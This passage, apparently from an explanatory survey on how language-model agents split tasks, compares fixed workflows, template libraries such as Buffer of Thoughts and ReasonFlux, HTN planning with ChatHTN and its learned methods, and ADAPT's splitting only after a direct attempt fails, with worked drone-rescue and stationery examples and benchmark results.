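The strong models gained on one subtask and lost on another. Their accuracy at choosing the operation fell from 100% to 86%, which is three mistakes in 22 test cases. Because the program makes the choice, even the best model can't correct a wrong one. Gowda treats the identical scores as an advantage because the result no longer depends on which model someone uses. This advantage is clearer for someone with a small model than for someone whose model made no mistakes before.

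A fixed workflow prevents omitted, invented and misordered steps in the kinds of requests it was designed for, but it doesn't help when a request needs a step that the workflow lacks. It can also take a lot of work to set up. Gowda's program only works because a person has named the parts of the scene. When the models had to name an unlabelled part themselves, their scores still ranged from 67% to 100%.

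People can also use a workflow to add steps that a model might omit. Yang and colleagues mention steps that recheck an answer or remove misleading details from the question. They also describe a common compromise in which people set the outline and the model splits each part further. In many systems that answer questions from documents, for example, people specify that the system should search first and then write, and the model chooses which searches to run.

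### Libraries of reusable outlines

A system can keep a library of outlines and choose one for each task. *Buffer of Thoughts* (2024) describes "thought templates", high-level guidelines drawn from problems the system has already solved. They fall into six categories, including mathematical reasoning, programming and scheduling. Given a new problem, the system retrieves the template whose numerical representation is most similar to the problem's, and a model fills in the details. The library also includes three general templates that can be used when no specific one fits.

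A good template for the stationery order might be "price each item, add the prices, then apply any discount on the total". A model that followed it would be less likely to forget the discount. But problems that sound alike can need different steps. Orders with and without a discount are about the same things and use nearly the same words, so a search by similarity might return a template with no discount step.

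Another problem, raised by *ReasonFlux* (2025), is that this kind of search works less well as the library grows. *ReasonFlux* therefore uses a more structured library, with templates that a model drew from solutions to difficult mathematics problems. This should make a relevant template easier to find, but its steps may still fail. To check whether they will work, a system needs to know the conditions under which each template applies.

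### Hierarchical task networks

Researchers in automated planning have long written templates with such conditions. In a *hierarchical task network* (HTN), a *primitive task* is a single action an agent can carry out, such as flying a drone from one place to another. It has preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which hold afterwards. A *compound task*, such as rescuing a survivor, has to be split first. A *method* is a template that specifies a compound task, the preconditions for the split, and the subtasks, which may be primitive or compound.

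*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem by its starting state, initial tasks, possible facts, primitive actions, compound tasks and methods. The planner uses the methods to replace compound tasks with subtasks until only primitive actions are left. The result is a solution if the agent can carry out these actions in order from the starting state. The methods therefore restrict which actions the planner tries and in what order, so it can't add a subtask that no method contains.

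Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, use the example of a drone that searches a disaster area called Alpha and carries survivors to a safe haven. Two of the methods are:

| Compound task | Preconditions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue in an area | The area has an unscanned location with clear weather outside the safe zone | Scan the location; check it for survivors; search and rescue in the area again |
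| Check a location for survivors | A survivor is there | Rescue the survivor; check the location again |

Both methods end by repeating their own task, so they work for any number of locations and survivors. When a task's effects already hold, for instance because no survivors are left at the location, a separate method that does nothing ends the repetition.

Suppose a survivor named Maria is at a location called Zulu. The planner scans Zulu, checks it for survivors and reaches the task "rescue Maria". An ordinary hierarchical task network (HTN) planner fails if it has no method that applies to this task. People therefore have to write methods for every situation in advance, which is the main obstacle to using HTNs.

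### How ChatHTN fills a gap

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, use a language model to fill such gaps. Their planner keeps a list of tasks and always works on the first one:

1. If the task is primitive, the planner applies its action, or abandons this line of planning if the preconditions don't hold.
2. If the task is compound, the planner tries each method that applies.
3. If no method leads to a plan, the planner asks ChatGPT to split the task into primitive ones.

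In an ordinary HTN, a compound task has no meaning beyond its methods. ChatGPT needs to know what the task should achieve, so people also write down each compound task's preconditions and effects. The effect of rescuing Maria is that she is at the safe haven. The prompt includes this information along with the current state and the available actions, and a second prompt turns the reply into a plain list of actions. In Xu and Muñoz-Avila's example, the list is:

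1. Fly the drone from the safe haven to Zulu.
2. Pick up Maria.
3. Fly back to the safe haven.
4. Drop Maria off.

The planner can catch some mistakes just by simulating the actions. If the return flight is missing, for example, the last action fails because the drone isn't at the safe haven. But if the last action is missing, the other three still work, and Maria ends up at the safe haven, still inside the drone.

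A *verifier task* catches this second kind of mistake. It is a primitive task that changes nothing, and its preconditions are the effects the compound task is meant to have. ChatHTN inserts one after each breakdown, so the planner can't continue unless Maria is at the safe haven. Otherwise, it backtracks.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that they also needed verifiers after human-written methods. These methods always produced correct plans on their own, but sometimes failed when the plan also included ChatGPT's task breakdowns. Evidently, a method's reliability can depend on the situations that the other methods in its library create.

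Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that every plan ChatHTN returns achieves its tasks, as defined by the effects that people wrote down. If a drone should collect injured survivors first but the effects don't include this, a plan that collects them later will still pass, and so will a plan with a pointless detour.

Each verifier also checks its task only at the moment the task ends. In the tower puzzle, if "put A on B" and "put B on C" are separate tasks, the planner could undo the first to achieve the second and then stop, leaving A on the table. Both tasks would still pass verification. To catch this, someone would have to add a higher task, such as "build the tower", whose effects include both conditions.

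Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN with GPT-4 Turbo on one problem each from package delivery, household cleaning and disaster rescue. They removed either a single method or all the methods for one compound task, and allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN solved every version, mostly at the first attempt, and correctly found no plan for three impossible problems. It needed the most attempts when methods for the top-level delivery task were missing: four with all of them removed, and five with one particular method removed.

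### From one rescue to a reusable method

When ChatHTN reaches "rescue John", it has to query ChatGPT again, although the task is essentially the same as an earlier one. Xu and Muñoz-Avila therefore extended ChatHTN to turn every successful breakdown by ChatGPT into a method. Once a breakdown passes the verifier, the system works out the method's preconditions and replaces specific names, such as "Maria" and "Zulu", with variables.

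It finds the preconditions by *goal regression*, which starts from the promised effect and goes through the actions in reverse. Let *g* be the set of facts that must hold after an action, *add* the facts that the action makes true, and *pre* its preconditions. The facts that must hold before the action are then

(*g* − *add*) ∪ *pre*

The promised effect is that Maria is at the safe haven. Here is the calculation with natural preconditions for each action:

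| Action, last to first | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
| Drop Maria at the safe haven | Drone at the safe haven, Maria in the drone |
| Fly from Zulu to the safe haven | Drone at Zulu, Maria in the drone |
| Pick up Maria at Zulu | Drone at Zulu, Maria at Zulu |
| Fly from the safe haven to Zulu | Drone at the safe haven, Maria at Zulu |

The last row gives the method's preconditions, which use variables in place of names and require a drone at the safe haven and a survivor at some location. After Maria's rescue, the drone is back at the safe haven and John is at Zulu, so the planner can reuse the four actions without querying ChatGPT.

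The preconditions also stop the planner from using a method in the wrong situation. Xu and Muñoz-Avila list a shorter rescue method that starts with picking up the survivor and requires the drone to be at the survivor's location already. It wouldn't apply to John, because the drone has just taken Maria to the safe haven.

They tested the learner on ten random rescue problems, each with five survivors, and ten random delivery problems, each with five packages. They removed one method at a time, ran every problem three times and deleted the learned methods after each run. With learning, the system made fewer calls to ChatGPT and solved as many problems or more.

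Making fewer calls can raise the success rate because each call is another chance for a mistake. Suppose ChatGPT splits a rescue correctly 80% of the time, and each of five rescues needs its own call. If the planner gets only one try at each, all five succeed 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. If the first correct answer becomes a method that works for the other four, all five succeed 80% of the time. Reusing a method also takes only a few hundred nanoseconds, while a call takes several seconds.

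Learning didn't solve the problem of missing top-level methods. Without the main delivery or rescue method, ChatGPT had to write the whole plan at once, and the success rate was low. Successful delivery plans had more than 50 actions.

The learned methods are also less general than the ones people wrote. Each is a fixed sequence of primitive actions, so it can't repeat its own task. If ChatGPT splits "check Zulu for survivors" when two people are there, the system learns a method that generalises the names but rescues exactly two people. If the next location has three, the system has to query ChatGPT again.

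### When the template doesn't fit

The main objection to templates is that they can impose the wrong structure on an unusual case. For example, the stationery shop might use a fixed workflow that prices each item, adds the prices, and takes 10% off if the total is over $20. One customer has a $5 voucher, which the shop deducts before any discount. This reduces the $23 order to $18, so no discount applies. The workflow still answers $20.70 because it has no step for vouchers. It will leave out the voucher every time, whereas a model that splits each order freely might do so only sometimes.

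One reply is to give the template preconditions. If the workflow requires that the customer has no voucher, the system can reject the workflow for this order and use something else, as ChatHTN does when no method applies. But someone has to anticipate vouchers to write that precondition. Goal regression can find preconditions automatically, but only when the effects of every action are known exactly, which is realistic for a simulated drone but rarely for office work.

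Another option is to keep several templates and choose among them, as the selector in *Select-Then-Decompose* does with whole decomposition methods. The choice can be wrong, and when a system retrieves an unsuitable thought template, the model may follow it anyway.

An HTN planner can recover more easily, as Meneguzzi and colleagues show. They had language models write short programs that estimate how many actions a partial plan still needs, and the planner used the estimates to decide which options to explore first. In a problem about stacking crates, for example, one program by Claude Opus 4.6 added four actions to its estimate for every crate in the way. A bad estimate slows the planner down but can't make it accept an invalid plan or permanently discard a good one. Across 180 problems in seven domains, the planner solved more problems with a setup chosen in advance than with either of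 two standard estimates. The models' programs had a smaller advantage in domains with more regular methods, perhaps because those methods leave fewer choices.

### Splitting only after a direct attempt fails

A third approach is to split a task only if the executor can't do it whole. In *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), the executor tries the whole task first. If it reports failure, a planner model writes a short plan, typically of three to five steps, and each step goes through the same procedure, up to a maximum depth. The planner joins steps with AND if all are necessary and with OR if they are alternatives. For instance, if the executor can't find a mug, the planner might suggest looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet.

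Prasad and colleagues compared this with other approaches on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and crafting items from recipes (TextCraft). All the approaches used GPT-3.5 and the same basic executor:

| Approach | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed plan written first | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| No separate plan, with retries | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
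| Splitting as needed | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

The fixed plan made no difference on household tasks, helped with crafting and nearly halved success in shopping. A plausible reason is that a crafting recipe has a known structure that a plan can follow, whereas a shopper doesn't know in advance what a search will return. Splitting tasks only as needed worked best in all three settings. It used about as many model calls as retrying, so extra calls alone don't explain the gain.

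The amount of splitting also followed the structure of the task. Some items in TextCraft need ingredients that the agent has to craft first, which gives each recipe a depth:

| Recipe depth | Success without splitting | Success with splitting as needed | Average levels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 78.2% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 38.7% | 2.8 |

The last column covers successful runs and counts the direct attempt as one level. GPT-3.5 is very old, and current models could probably do many of these tasks directly, in which case this approach would not split them.

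Its weak point is that the executor has to recognise its own failures. In these environments, the executor could see how the game or website responded to each action, and Prasad and colleagues found that its reports closely matched the actual results. A model that overlooks the stationery discount gets no such feedback. It answers $23 and reports success, so the system never splits the task.

Failed attempts also waste computation. *EffGen* reports a comparison on 1,000 requests between deciding in advance whether to split and splitting only after a single agent fails. The success rates were statistically indistinguishable, but deciding in advance wasted 23% less computation. EffGen decides using simple rules based on length and keywords, such as counting each "and" as a sign of another requirement. Even so, its decisions about whether a request needed splitting matched those of human annotators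 95.2% of the time. When the agent can't undo an action, such as buying the wrong product, trying first can do much more harm than wasting some computation.
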